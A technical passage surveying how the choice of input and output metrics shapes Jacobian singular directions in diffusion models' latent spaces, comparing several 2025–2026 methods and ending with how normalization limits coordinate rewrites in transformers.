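At T, a step of length one is about equally typical in the uniform-brightness and fine-pattern directions. At 0.6T, a step of length 14 in uniform brightness is about as typical as a step of length one in the fine pattern. Using the inverse covariance as the input metric at 0.6T would therefore multiply the response to uniform brightness by about 14 relative to the response to the fine pattern.

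This could affect the finding about spatial frequencies. Natural images vary much more in coarse patterns than in fine ones, so the inverse covariance would favour low frequencies increasingly as the noise decreases, and the shift from low to high frequencies might shrink or disappear. It would be worth recomputing the spectra this way before attributing the shift to the network alone. Independent evidence supports the coarse-to-fine order of the edits, but how strongly this order appears in the singular vectors depends on the input metric.

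Someone could still defend the dot product at later steps by comparing changes with the noise alone, because the noise in x_t has the same variance in every direction at every t. Euclidean length then measures how well the noise hides a change, whereas the inverse covariance measures how ordinary the change is among noisy images. The two agree near T and diverge later, so the choice depends on the question. (The next section discusses metrics based on the model's own estimate of the image distribution.)

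### Linearity does not select an inner product for h-space

The dot product in h-space has a weaker justification. Park and colleagues adopt it because Kwon and colleagues found that h-space has a locally linear structure. But the experiments on linearity involved only adding changes and multiplying them by numbers, and both operations survive any invertible linear relabelling. If h' = Ah, then

A(h + aΔh₁ + bΔh₂) = h' + a(AΔh₁) + b(AΔh₂).

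The edits are the same in the new coordinates, and they combine in the same way and with the same strengths. But A can make two independent edits orthogonal or nearly parallel, and can make either one longer than the other. If Δh₁ produces a smile and Δh₂ makes a face younger, experiments that only scale and add them can't show which is longer or what angle they form.

At most, linearity supports using the same inner product throughout a region of h-space, but it does not determine which one. If h has 32,768 numbers, any symmetric positive definite matrix G_out of that size defines an inner product, and such a matrix has about 537 million independent entries. The dot product is the one defined by the identity matrix.

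The pullback metric cannot correct a poor choice of metric on the output space (the ambient metric). *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) notes that, for image generators, the pullback metric "inherits the limitations of the ambient metric".

Park and colleagues used two different output metrics. In the earlier paper, they reduced the computation by summing each channel of h over its spatial positions, which would leave 512 numbers for a bottleneck of 512 × 8 × 8. A change that raises a channel at one position and lowers it equally at another then has length zero, although it has a positive length in the full h-space. The directions from this pooled version also changed attributes such as age, gender and facial expression. Summing is a linear operation, so linearity gives no reason to prefer either version.

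In *GeoNaviDiff*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) question whether straight lines are suitable in h-space, because adding a vector to h usually changes the length of h. Even a step at right angles to h makes it longer, by about 12% if the step is half as long as h. Earlier research had found that the length of h is correlated with the lengths of the activations in the skip connections, and that disrupting this relationship causes visible artefacts. Sun and colleagues therefore rescale h to length one and move it along a sphere.

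Their argument suggests that the length of h has some practical importance, but it doesn't show that the dot product is the right way to measure small changes. The sphere is defined by Euclidean length, so stretching some channels would turn it into an ellipsoid. An edit that preserves the original length of h would generally change the length computed from the stretched channels.

### When h-space is the input

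Haas and colleagues differentiate the map from h to the predicted noise while holding x_t fixed, so the input metric is the dot product in h-space. At a given time step, the estimate of the clean image changes by −√(1 − α_t)/√α_t times the change in predicted noise. Since this factor is the same for every pixel, the directions that most change the predicted noise also most change the estimated image.

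In the face model, the leading directions opened or closed the eyes and mouth or raised the eyebrows. Directions found on one face caused similar changes on others. Directions from models that generate churches and bedrooms also changed the images but were harder to interpret. Haas and colleagues apply a direction found at one time step throughout generation, so the edited image again depends on more than the derivative at a single point.

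A mask can also restrict the search to part of the image by setting the predicted noise outside a chosen region to zero before the calculation, so that only changes inside the region count. This is equivalent to using a diagonal output metric with ones for pixels inside the region and zeros elsewhere. The metric is only positive semidefinite, because changes outside the region have length zero. Here the user chooses the output metric explicitly, to specify which part of the image matters.

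The dot product on the predicted noise is reasonable because training minimizes squared Euclidean error in that space, but the dot product on h has no comparable justification. In Park and colleagues' method, the input is the noisy image, whose Euclidean length has some support near t = T, and the output is h. In Haas and colleagues' method, h is the input. An unsuitable metric on h can therefore do more harm to Haas and colleagues' directions if a few singular values dominate, because the top right singular vector is then more sensitive to the input metric than to the output metric.

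Composing the two maps avoids the need to choose an inner product for h-space. Let K be the Jacobian from h to the predicted noise. The product KJ describes the part of the response to x_t that passes through the bottleneck, and its singular vectors require inner products only for x_t and the predicted noise. An invertible linear change of coordinates from h to Ah replaces J with AJ and K with KA^(-1), which leaves KJ unchanged. This is equivalent to using Park and colleagues' search with G_out = K^T K, which measures a change in h by the length of the change it causes in the predicted noise.

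A method from November 2026 shows how the Euclidean choice can enter a calculation that does not otherwise need it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds*, blend a photograph of a face with an artistic style. They start from a weighted average x_m of the two noisy codes, then adjust it to reduce

δ|h(x_m) − h(x_c)|² + (1 − δ)|h(x_s) − h(x_m)|²,

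where x_c is the code of the photograph, x_s is the code of the style image and δ is the weight on the photograph. This quantity depends on how one measures length in h-space but not in the space of codes. Its gradient is proportional to J^T r, where r is a difference between vectors in h-space.

To save time, Li and colleagues keep only the part of J^T r along the top right singular vector of J. The result therefore depends on the input metric, since a different metric would give a different direction for each adjustment. The procedure can also stop when no improvement remains along that direction, even if other directions would help. Li and colleagues report that including more singular vectors changed their results only slightly, so the approximation may do little harm in this application.

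### Directions in the prompt embedding

In a text-to-image model, one can also search for directions in the prompt's embedding, the list of vectors that represents its text. In *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions*, Dehayem Kenfouo, Zweig and colleagues (2026) look for the changes to this embedding that most affect the predicted noise, to make images from the same prompt differ more from each other while still matching it.

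They calculate the leading directions at one noisy image, divide them into separate groups, and assign one group to each image. They then perturb each image's prompt with a random mixture of the directions in its group. The perturbation is strong at the start of generation and fades to zero. They choose its strength by maximizing the differences between the predicted images while limiting how much worse the images match the prompt.

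The search again requires the directions to be orthonormal under the dot product. Here the program then multiplies the perturbation to each token (a word or piece of a word) by the length of that token's embedding. If the lengths differ, the perturbation no longer lies in the span of the chosen singular vectors. A search that from the start measured each token's change relative to the length of its embedding would use a different input metric and could choose other directions.

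Dehayem Kenfouo and colleagues compared their method with ordinary DDIM generation and two other ways of increasing variety, CADS and TPSO. CADS adds Gaussian noise to the embedding and gradually removes it, while TPSO optimizes changes to the embedding. They used 500 captions from MS-COCO and 500 inpainting tasks, in which the model fills in a missing part of a picture. Each method made five images per task from the same starting noises.

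The first number in each cell is the CLIP score, where higher means closer agreement with the prompt. The second is the average similarity between images generated from the same prompt, measured with the vision model DINOv2, where lower means more variety.

| Task and model | DDIM | CADS | TPSO | Pullback directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 31.40 / 0.59 | 31.25 / 0.55 | 30.96 / 0.51 | 31.32 / 0.57 |
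| Captions, Stable Diffusion XL | 32.00 / 0.69 | 31.77 / 0.64 | 31.70 / 0.63 | 31.42 / 0.56 |
| Inpainting, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.00 / 0.89 | 31.93 / 0.87 | 31.98 / 0.88 | 31.88 / 0.85 |
| Inpainting, Stable Diffusion XL | 32.21 / 0.91 | 32.04 / 0.89 | 32.14 / 0.90 | 32.11 / 0.88 |

The pullback directions gave the most variety in three of the four settings. With captions and Stable Diffusion 1.5, they gave less variety than both CADS and TPSO, though they matched the prompts better. With captions and Stable Diffusion XL, they gave the most variety but the worst agreement with the prompts. Two other measures of variety ranked the pullback method the same way in each setting. They are a useful check because the method uses a DINO model to choose the strength of its perturbations, which could give it an advantage on the DINOv2 measure.

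CADS is the most useful comparison because its perturbations are random and need no Jacobian. The pullback method beat CADS on both agreement and variety only for inpainting with Stable Diffusion XL, and the difference in agreement was small. In the other settings, one method had better agreement and the other more variety, so a different perturbation strength might account for some of the difference. The results suggest that singular directions can be useful for prompts, but don't show a general advantage over random noise.

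The researchers compared their directions with those of Park and colleagues, starting from the same noisy image. In their example pictures, changing the noisy image x_t mostly caused local changes, and larger steps added distortions. Changing the prompt caused broader changes in meaning, but large steps also reduced image quality. They used strengths of 0.005 to 0.05 for the noisy image and 0.1 to 2.5 for the prompt, and note that the two ranges are not comparable because the spaces have different scales. The example therefore cannot show which kind of direction has more effect for a change of a given size.

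### What successful edits say about the metric

An edit that opens a person's eyes without changing the rest of the face can be useful whichever inner product was used to find it. Haas and colleagues' transfers to other faces are especially good evidence of usefulness, since a direction chosen for one image could easily have failed on the others.

But many inner products can lead to useful directions. Suppose that someone replaces the dot product on the inputs with another G_in, whose eigenvalues lie between a and b. Let w be the new top direction, rescaled to Euclidean length one. Since w has the greatest response relative to its length under G_in,

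|Jw|²/(w^T G_in w) ≥ |Jv₁|²/(v₁^T G_in v₁) ≥ σ₁²/b.

Since w^T G_in w is at least a, |Jw| is at least σ₁√(a/b). In the brightness example at t = 0.6T, if no direction varies more than uniform brightness or less than the fine pattern, then b/a is about 210, and a Euclidean unit step along w produces at least 7% of the greatest possible response.

If a Jacobian with a 196,608-dimensional input had 50 singular values equal to σ₁ and the rest equal to zero, a typical random unit vector would have a response of only about 1.6% of σ₁. Both v₁ and w would have a larger response, even if they pointed in different directions. A comparison with random vectors can therefore show that a search finds directions with a strong effect, but it is a weak test of the metric.

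The other evidence has the same limitation. Projecting random vectors onto a 50-dimensional subspace gave meaningful edits, so an edit can succeed without following a particular singular vector. Full and pooled versions of h-space both worked, although they use different output metrics. Haas and colleagues also found directions for pose, smile, gender and age using the principal components of h, which describe how h varies between images and require no Jacobian.

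A better test would calculate directions for the same images under several input and output metrics. Researchers would scale the edits so that each changes the final image by the same amount, include every leading direction instead of choosing attractive examples, and ask people who do not know which metric was used to judge how many attributes changed. If edits from one metric consistently changed fewer attributes, that would be a practical reason to prefer it for editing that kind of image.

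## Other metrics for the latent space of diffusion models

The dot product on h-space has little justification, so several groups have measured changes to noisy images in other ways. Some of these methods give only distances and shortest paths, while others also pick out directions. The most obvious alternative is to measure a change to the starting noise by the size of the change it causes in the pixels of the finished image, but this gives a flat geometry.

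### Pulling back image distance

Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, prove this for the deterministic sampler. In the limit of many small steps, DDIM follows a differential equation that carries each starting noise x_T to an image x₀. The equation also runs backwards, and x_T and x₀ have the same number of coordinates, so the sampler is a smooth invertible map between spaces of equal dimension. The proof has four steps:

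1. Under the pullback metric, a path through the noise space is as long as the path of images it decodes to.
2. With Euclidean image distance, the shortest path between images x_a and x_b is the straight line (1 − s)x_a + s x_b, with s running from 0 to 1.
3. Running the sampler backwards turns each point on this line into a starting noise, which gives a path through the noise space.
4. No other path between the same endpoints can be shorter, so this is the shortest one.

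Every shortest path therefore decodes to a cross-fade, in which one picture fades out while the other fades in. If the model works on VAE codes, the cross-fade blends the codes rather than the pixels. Step 3 fails for a VAE decoder because a decoder with 32 inputs can produce only a 32-dimensional surface of images, and the straight line between two such images usually leaves that surface.

Karczewski and colleagues conclude that this pullback metric is practically useless. Their conclusion is fair for distances and paths, but the sampler's Jacobian still has singular vectors. Suppose the coordinates of the clean images are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations sᵢ. The sampler then multiplies coordinate i of the noise by approximately sᵢ, so the pullback metric is diag(s₁², s₂², …) everywhere and is therefore flat. If the noise space has the dot product as its inner product,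 the singular vectors are the coordinate axes ordered by sᵢ, which are the principal components of the images. The singular vectors can pick out these directions even though the pullback metric is flat, because they also depend on the inner product, which comes from the noise distribution.

The result also depends on the output metric. Replacing pixel distance with LPIPS would change the shortest paths from cross-fades to the shortest LPIPS paths through the space of all pixel arrays, realistic or not, because the sampler can in principle reach every array.

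A local version of the argument applies to Park and colleagues' map from x_t to h-space. If its Jacobian has full row rank, small changes to x_t can move h in any direction. A path then connects two nearby noisy images along which h first moves in a straight line and then stays still. So this pullback metric is also locally flat, apart from its null directions.

### The Fisher metric on denoising distributions

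Karczewski and colleagues replace the deterministic sampler with a random one. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy image x_t, and the denoising distribution p(x₀ | x_t) gives their probabilities. The Fisher metric measures how much a small change to x_t alters this distribution:

G = E[∇log p(x₀ | x_t) ∇log p(x₀ | x_t)^T],

where the gradients are with respect to x_t. Let σ² = 1 − α_t be the variance of the noise in x_t, and let H be the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of log p_t, the log density of noisy images. Raju and Zhang (2026), in *The Loss Floor of Denoising Score Matching*, give the formula

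G = I/σ² + H.

This equals α_t/σ⁴ times the covariance of the clean images that could have produced x_t. A change to x_t is therefore long if it points in a direction in which the noise has left the clean image uncertain. For example, if a blurred face might have an open or a closed mouth, pushing x_t towards "open" shifts a lot of probability to images with open mouths.

At t = T, x_t contains almost no information about the clean image, so all denoising distributions are nearly the same and the metric is nearly zero. Karczewski and colleagues avoid this by treating time as an extra coordinate. A point in their "spacetime" is a pair z = (x_t, t), and a path can add noise, move, and then remove the noise.

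The lengths are easy to compute because the denoising distributions form an exponential family. The Gaussian noise contributes the factor exp(−|x_t − √α_t x₀|²/2σ²), and after expanding the square, x₀ appears only through x₀ and |x₀|². The coefficients of these two terms are

η = (√α_t x_t/σ², −α_t/2σ²),

and their expected values are μ = (E[x₀ | x_t], E[|x₀|² | x_t]). The metric is (∂η/∂z)^T(∂μ/∂z), and the squared length of a short step is approximately the dot product of the change in η with the change in μ. The denoiser gives the first part of μ directly, and one Jacobian-vector product with a random vector gives an estimate of the second. Nobody has to run the sampler to measure a path.

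The output metric is the Fisher metric on distributions of images. There is no input metric, so the method gives distances and paths but no preferred directions. The length of the shortest path between two nearly clean images is their "diffusion edit distance". For 20 random pairs of images from each of ten ImageNet classes, this distance correlated at about −7% with LPIPS and 53% with SSIM (presumably with the sign of SSIM reversed, since SSIM rises with similarity), so it is not a substitute for perceptual distance. It is also slow to compute, taking about six minutes per pair on one graphics card with the largest model.

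The paths did better in chemistry. Karczewski and colleagues looked for paths that take a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, between two stable shapes while avoiding high-energy ones. The highest energy on each of their 1,000 paths averaged 37.4, close to the lowest possible value of 36.4. The best competing method averaged 42.5 and needed 1.29 billion energy evaluations, while theirs needed 32 million, including those for the training data. They did not run the same procedure along a path chosen with another metric, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from the Fisher metric.

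Finding directions would require a second form, and Raju and Zhang's main result suggests one. The network is trained to recover the noise in x_t, but x_t does not fully determine that noise, so even a perfect network has some loss. They prove that this minimum loss is a weighted average of the trace of G over all noise levels. The trace is the sum of G's eigenvalues relative to the identity matrix, so the training loss already uses the dot product on noisy images. If the dot product is also the input metric, the top directions at x_t are the principal components of the clean images that x_t might have come from. These directions would show what is still undetermined about the clean image at that step. In spacetime, however, ranking directions would also require a rule for comparing a change in x_t with a change in t.

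### Metrics from the Jacobian of the score

The score is the gradient of log p_t, and it points towards more probable noisy images. It equals the predicted noise multiplied by −1/σ, so a diffusion model already provides it. If the model is exact, the Jacobian of the score is the Hessian H. Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, propose the metric

G = J^T J, where J is the Jacobian of the score.

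One metric measures the length of a change to x_t by the length of the change it causes in the score. The ICML 2026 abstract *Extracting the Data Manifold from Diffusion Models* calls this metric "non-conformal". A conformal metric multiplies the dot product by a number that varies from point to point, so at each point it scales lengths equally in all directions. An earlier method that Saito and Matsubara call GeoDiff uses a conformal metric based on the density of noisy images.

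If noisy images are Gaussian with covariance C_t, then H = −C_t^(-1). In the previous section's example at t = 0.6T, noisy images have a standard deviation of 14.3 in uniform brightness and about 1 in a fine pattern. The table gives the length, under the metric, of a Euclidean unit step in each of these directions.

| Metric | Formula | Uniform brightness | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | I | 1 | 1 |
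| Inverse covariance | C_t^(-1) | 0.07 | 1 |
| Score Jacobian | C_t^(-2) | 0.005 | 1 |
| Fisher, at fixed t | I/σ² − C_t^(-1) | 1 | 0 |

The score-Jacobian metric assigns short lengths to steps in directions in which images vary and long lengths to steps in directions in which they don't. The Fisher metric does the opposite. For Gaussian data, both metrics have the same eigenvectors as C_t but rank them in opposite orders, so the top eigenvector is a change typical of images under the Fisher metric and a change atypical of them under the score-Jacobian metric. The Fisher metric measures how much a step changes the model's prediction, while the score-Jacobian metric measures how much it takes x_t away from the data.

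Saito and Matsubara use the metric to separate directions along the data, which they define as the right singular vectors of J with small singular values, from directions off the data, which have large ones. They compare input vectors of equal Euclidean length, so their input metric is Euclidean, and their output metric on the score is Euclidean too. The noise covariance gives some support for both choices. Its inverse gives the dot product for changes to x_t, as in the previous section, and the covariance itself gives the dot product for the score, which is a list of sensitivities. A linear change of coordinates on the noisy images leaves the directions the same if the noise covariance is transformed with it. The directions still depend on the designer's decision to add equal noise to every pixel or VAE coordinate, which makes both dot products Euclidean up to scale.

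The directions along the data also depend less on the metric as the noise shrinks. *Riemannian Metric Matching for Scalable Geometric Modeling of Distributions* (2026) cites a proof that I + σ²H converges to the projection onto directions along the data. H therefore shrinks those directions towards zero relative to the others, so they approach a null space. The directions off the data still depend on the input metric, because they are the orthogonal complement of that space.

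In real models, the small and large singular values are less sharply separated. Saito and Matsubara examined Stable Diffusion's 16,384-dimensional codes and found hundreds of singular values near zero at low noise. The gap between small and large singular values narrowed as noise increased. Near t = T, J is close to a multiple of the identity, so its singular values are nearly equal. Their interpolations looked best between 0.4T and 0.6T, where the gap is only moderate and dividing the two groups requires a threshold.

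#### Shortest paths between pictures

To interpolate between two pictures, Saito and Matsubara run DDIM inversion to 0.6T, join the noisy codes by a chain of points, and adjust the points to minimize the sum of squared score changes between neighbours. They then denoise each point. This metric is also the pullback of a dot product, here through the score function, whose input and output have the same dimension. It is therefore flat wherever J has full rank, and shortest paths there, if short enough, correspond to straight lines in the space of scores. Pixel pullbacks are unhelpful because a straight line in pixel space is a cross-fade, not because they are flat. A path with steadily changing scores need not be a cross-fade.

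The clearest test takes three consecutive video frames, uses the first and third as endpoints, and compares the interpolated frame with the real second frame. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, on three sets of clips (natural scenes, people, and buildings). LERP follows a straight line between the noisy codes, which is the shortest path under the dot product, and SLERP follows an arc that preserves the codes' length. "Tuned" means the method first adjusted the text prompt to fit the two endpoint frames.

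| Path | Prompt | Scenes | People | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LERP | Not tuned | 12.1 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| SLERP | Not tuned | 15.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Score Jacobian | Not tuned | 13.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| SLERP | Tuned | 9.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| GeoDiff | Tuned | 13.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Score Jacobian | Tuned | 8.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

In Saito and Matsubara's main comparison, their paths use tuned prompts and SLERP does not, and their error on natural scenes is 43% lower. When both methods use tuned prompts, their error is still consistently lower, by 11% on natural scenes, 21% on people and 27% on buildings. Most of the improvement on natural scenes therefore comes from tuning the prompt.

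The comparison with the Euclidean shortest path (LERP) is incomplete because it has no results for LERP with a tuned prompt. Without tuning, LERP had a lower squared error than the score-Jacobian path on two of the three sets. But squared error penalizes blur only lightly, and LERP's pictures were blurry. LERP did worse on all three sets by LPIPS.

#### Correcting the effect of a prompt

Image generators usually exaggerate the effect of a prompt by adding a multiple of the difference between the scores with and without it. This technique, classifier-free guidance, makes pictures match the prompt better but can make them look unnatural. Saito and Matsubara replace the added term Δs with the solution Δ of

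(I + λG)Δ = Δs.

The exact solution divides the component of Δs along each right singular vector of J by 1 + λσᵢ², where σᵢ is the corresponding singular value. This mostly removes changes that point off the data. The identity matrix in the equation is the Euclidean input metric. On 30,000 images at a guidance scale of 7.5, the correction improved FID from 14.29 to 13.81 (lower is better) and left prompt agreement unchanged at 0.314.

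The Euclidean version of this correction would set G = I, which would shrink all of Δs equally and so amount to using a lower guidance scale. Their results include one such case, uncorrected guidance at a scale of 5, which had an FID of 11.69 and an agreement of 0.313. The lower scale thus improved FID much more than the correction did, with a small loss of agreement. Comparing the two methods at exactly equal agreement would be more informative.

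The program also takes only one step of an iterative solver. A second step improved FID to 13.12, but a third worsened it to 23.03. Saito and Matsubara attribute the worsening to accumulated approximation errors. The experiment supports the approximate correction more than it supports the full set of singular directions.

### Semantic maps with null directions

Another way to avoid the flat geometry is to stop treating the finished image as the output. Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Determinism of Randomness*, follow the sampler with an image encoder such as CLIP or DINO, whose features summarize what a picture shows. If J is the Jacobian of the combined map from noise to features, the metric is

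G = J^T G_out J,

where G_out measures distance between features. Many pictures have nearly the same features, so G has null directions, along which the noise can change without changing the meaning. Yan and colleagues use this to explain why two random seeds can give such different results for one prompt. Most changes to the noise have little effect on meaning, but a few have a large one.

Yan and colleagues define the sensitive directions as the orthogonal complement of the null directions under the dot product, a choice of metric that the distribution of the starting noise supports. They also keep the length of the noise fixed, so changes stay on a sphere. Finding null directions is not strong evidence by itself, because they exist whenever the feature vector has fewer numbers than the noise.

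Computing J for a whole sampling run takes a lot of computation, so the practical method instead uses the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt at a high noise level. It removes the part of this difference that would change the length of the noise, adds a small multiple of the rest to the starting noise, and rescales the result to the length of the starting noise.

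To check this substitute, Yan and colleagues measured how features responded to it and to 32 random directions. They computed the singular vectors of these 33 responses and found that the leading 16 contained 96% to 99% of the substitute's squared length in six models. This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the substitute was one of the 33 directions, and the leading 16 would contain about half of its squared length even if the responses had no structure. A more useful result is that the substitute changed the features 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as the average random direction of the same length.

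The method also improved generated pictures. On one set of prompts, it raised SDXL's PickScore, which predicts human preferences, from 17.05 to 17.37, while a trained method for choosing the noise scored 17.05. Yan and colleagues show example pictures in which a random step fails to help, but they don't report scores for random steps, which would be the natural control.

They varied the output metric by using six encoders with one image generator. For each encoder, they measured the response to six random directions, and in every case the responses were spread over almost all six dimensions. This rules out a single dominant direction. The experiment did not compare the singular vectors themselves, so it doesn't show whether the encoders agree on which directions matter.

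### Training the map to be closer to an isometry

An older approach changes the model instead of the metric. Hahm, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, add a term to the training loss that encourages equal steps in x_t to cause equal changes in h-space. With J as the Jacobian from x_t to h, the term is

E[tr(R²)] / E[tr(R)]², where R = J^T G_out J G_in^(-1).

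The eigenvalues of R are the squared singular values of J under the two metrics, and the training term is smallest when they are all equal. J would then have no top direction, as would also happen if StyleGAN2's similar term were fully minimized. Training can't fully achieve this here, because h has fewer coordinates than x_t and some singular values must be zero, but it can make the values less unequal. G_out is the dot product on h-space. For G_in, Hahm and colleagues treat noisy images as points on a sphere, since nearly all high-dimensional Gaussian vectors have about the same length.

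On a face model, training with this term reduced perceptual path length, a measure of how abruptly images change along a path, from 648 to 455. FID worsened slightly, from 15.89 to 16.18. A measure of how unequal the singular values are fell from 497 to 180. The size of the leading singular values thus depends partly on training, and can differ greatly between two generators of similar quality.

Hahm and colleagues also tried replacing the spherical input metric with a Euclidean one, which makes theirs the only one of these studies to vary G_in directly. The Euclidean metric gave a path length of 619 and an FID of 16.60, both worse than with the spherical metric. They take this as support for the spherical metric.

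However, the two metrics should hardly differ. "Euclidean" here means the dot product in stereographic coordinates, which map the sphere onto a flat space. In those coordinates the spherical metric is the identity matrix times a scalar, so at any one point both metrics give the same singular vectors. The scalar depends on only one coordinate of x_t, which is tiny compared with the sphere's radius of about 443 for a 256 × 256 colour image. The scalar therefore varies by only about half a percent between typical noises, and a constant factor doesn't affect the loss. Something else, such as the implementation or variation between training runs, probably explains most of the gap. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would help settle this.

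### Comparisons that nobody has run

The four approaches use their metrics for different purposes, which makes their results hard to compare.

| Work | G_in | G_out | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karczewski and colleagues | None | Fisher, on denoising distributions | Distances and paths |
| Saito and Matsubara | Euclidean, for directions only | Euclidean, on the score | Paths, and directions along and off the data |
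| Yan and colleagues | Euclidean, on a sphere of noises | Distance between image features | Sensitive and null directions |
| Hahm and colleagues | Spherical | Euclidean, on h-space | A model with more equal singular values |

None of these studies compares its metric with Park and colleagues' pullback from h-space on the same images. Saito and Matsubara leave out methods based on intermediate layers because skip connections let information bypass those layers. This is a reasonable objection to treating h-space as a complete description of an image, but it does not show which method finds better edits.

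No one has kept Park and colleagues' map and changed only the input metric. The score Jacobian H could supply the new metric without estimating a covariance matrix from data, because −H equals the inverse covariance when noisy images are Gaussian. For other distributions, −H can have negative eigenvalues, which is why Saito and Matsubara use J^T J instead. J^T J has no negative eigenvalues, but it weights directions more unequally. In the brightness example, it would multiply the response to uniform brightness by about 200 relative to the fine pattern, compared with about 14 for the inverse covariance. Power iteration would also have to solve a linear system in the chosen metric at each round. Saito and Matsubara's solver failed at its third step, which suggests that this could be difficult in practice.

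## Changing a network's coordinates without changing its function

A researcher can change the coordinates of a trained network's hidden activations without changing any of its outputs. If a measurement on the activations changes after such a rewrite, it depends on the coordinates and not only on the network's function. Experiments with these rewrites show how much the geometry of a hidden layer can change. However, the normalization layers in transformers rule out most of these rewrites, which is the best argument for using Euclidean length in transformers.

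### Rewriting a hidden layer

Let h be a hidden vector, and suppose the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix D, replace

h by Dh and W by WD^(-1).

The next layer still computes WD^(-1)Dh = Wh, so all later results are the same. For example, let W have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let h = (2, 3), so that Wh = (5, 3). With D = diag(10, 1), the hidden vector becomes (20, 3), the weight matrix WD^(-1) has rows (0.1, 1) and (0, 1), and the product is still (5, 3).

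If h comes directly from a linear layer, that layer's weights can absorb D without changing the architecture. If h comes from a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, D usually has to be added as an extra linear layer.

### Cain's experiments

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried this on two small classifiers: a two-layer network for handwritten digits, and a convolutional network that reached 68% accuracy on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 after five passes through the training data. Cain multiplied a hidden layer by D and adjusted the final classifier's weights to compensate. Cain then compared the hidden vectors before and after, using cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) and each image's ten nearest neighbours by that measure.

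| | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the same prediction | 100% | 100% |
| Mean absolute change in cosine | 0.133 | 0.050 |
| Overlap of neighbour lists | 0.721 | 0.723 |

The scores for each class changed by only about 0.00001, which is rounding error. The overlap is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. Two lists of ten with 8.4 neighbours in common have an overlap of 0.72, so only about 16% of each list changed. Cain concludes from the overlap that about 28% of the neighbours changed, which overstates the effect.

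Cain then varied the condition number of D, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. When the condition number is 1, D is a rotation, possibly with a uniform change of scale, and preserves all cosines. The changes grew with the condition number. At 20, the mean change in cosine on CIFAR-10 was 0.08 and the overlap was 0.63, or about 7.7 neighbours in common out of ten. The nearest neighbour changed for 37% of images, although the predictions remained identical.

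Cain chose these matrices, so the experiments show how much the geometry can change, not how much it differs between ordinary training runs. Milder changes had smaller effects in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026), which rescales each of the 32 hidden units in ten small networks by a factor between 0.5 and 2 and measures the paths their representations take during training. On average, the paths became 5% shorter and the distances between their endpoints 7% shorter. The ratio of path length to endpoint distance, which measures how winding a path is, rose by only 2.4%. Rotating or reordering the units changed none of these numbers.

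One remedy Cain suggests is whitening, which amounts to using the inverse covariance as the metric. In the digits network, the eigenvalues of the covariance C ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so the whitening matrix, C^(-1/2), has a condition number of about 49. This is larger than the condition number of 20 in the CIFAR-10 sweep, so choosing between Euclidean length and the inverse covariance can matter more than the change of coordinates there.

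### What the rewrite does to singular vectors

Cain measured cosines and neighbours, not singular vectors, but the effect on singular vectors follows from the chain rule. Let J be the Jacobian from the network's input to h, and K the Jacobian from h to the output. After the rewrite,

J' = DJ, K' = KD^(-1) and K'J' = KJ.

The Jacobian of the whole network and its SVD stay the same. The SVDs of J and K, the Jacobians of the two parts, generally change, because using the dot product on Dh is equivalent to using the metric D^T D on h, as the output metric for J and the input metric for K. Changing the coordinates of h could therefore change Park and colleagues' directions in the space of noisy images, even though the image coordinates stay the same.

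A single class score shows how large the effect can be. If the score's gradient with respect to h is g, its only singular direction is g before the rewrite and (D^T D)^(-1) g afterwards, in the old coordinates. If D has condition number κ, the cosine of the angle between them can be as small as 2κ/(κ² + 1), so the worst-case angle is about 37 degrees for κ = 2 and 84 degrees for κ = 20. If the layer is wide, the stretches of D are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 20, and g has no special relation to them, the typical angle is about 55 degrees.

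Cosines between hidden vectors can change much less than this. In a wide layer, two unrelated random vectors are nearly orthogonal both before and after such a rewrite, so their cosine hardly changes. So Cain's modest average changes in cosine do not imply that the singular vectors would be stable.

No published study appears to have measured a Jacobian's singular vectors before and after a rewrite that stretches some directions more than others. The closest is *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026), which multiplied the residual stream of the language model Qwen3.5-9B by two from layer 20 onwards while preserving the model's function. No output score changed by more than 0.000014, but the average diagonal entry of the Jacobian from layer 19 to the last layer exactly doubled. A uniform factor changes only the singular values, so this test does not show how uneven stretching affects the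 singular vectors. The rewrite also requires a multiplier on the skip connections that ordinary transformers do not have.

### Why normalization restricts the coordinates

Cain could use any invertible D because the next operation was linear. In most current transformers, each block first normalizes the residual stream. The usual method, RMSNorm, computes

n(h) = √d h/|h|,

where d is the number of coordinates and |h| is the Euclidean length of h. (It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which the next weight matrix can absorb.) The dot product is thus part of the network's own computation.

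In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) work out which changes of coordinates remain possible. If the residual stream h becomes Mh, the next weights can undo the change only if some matrix T satisfies n(Mh) = T n(h) for every nonzero h. They prove that such a T exists only if M is a rotation or reflection multiplied by a number.

For example, let M = diag(10, 1), which stretches the first axis. M preserves the directions of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their normalized versions don't change, and T must leave both unchanged. T must therefore be the identity. But M sends (1, 1) to (10, 1), which has a different normalized version, so the identity fails for (1, 1).

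For the general proof, writing out the condition gives

M^(-1)T h = (|h|/|Mh|) h.

Therefore, M^(-1)T sends every vector to a multiple of itself. A linear map can do this only if the multiple is the same number μ for all vectors, so |Mh| = |h|/μ for every h. Since M changes all lengths by the same factor, it preserves angles.

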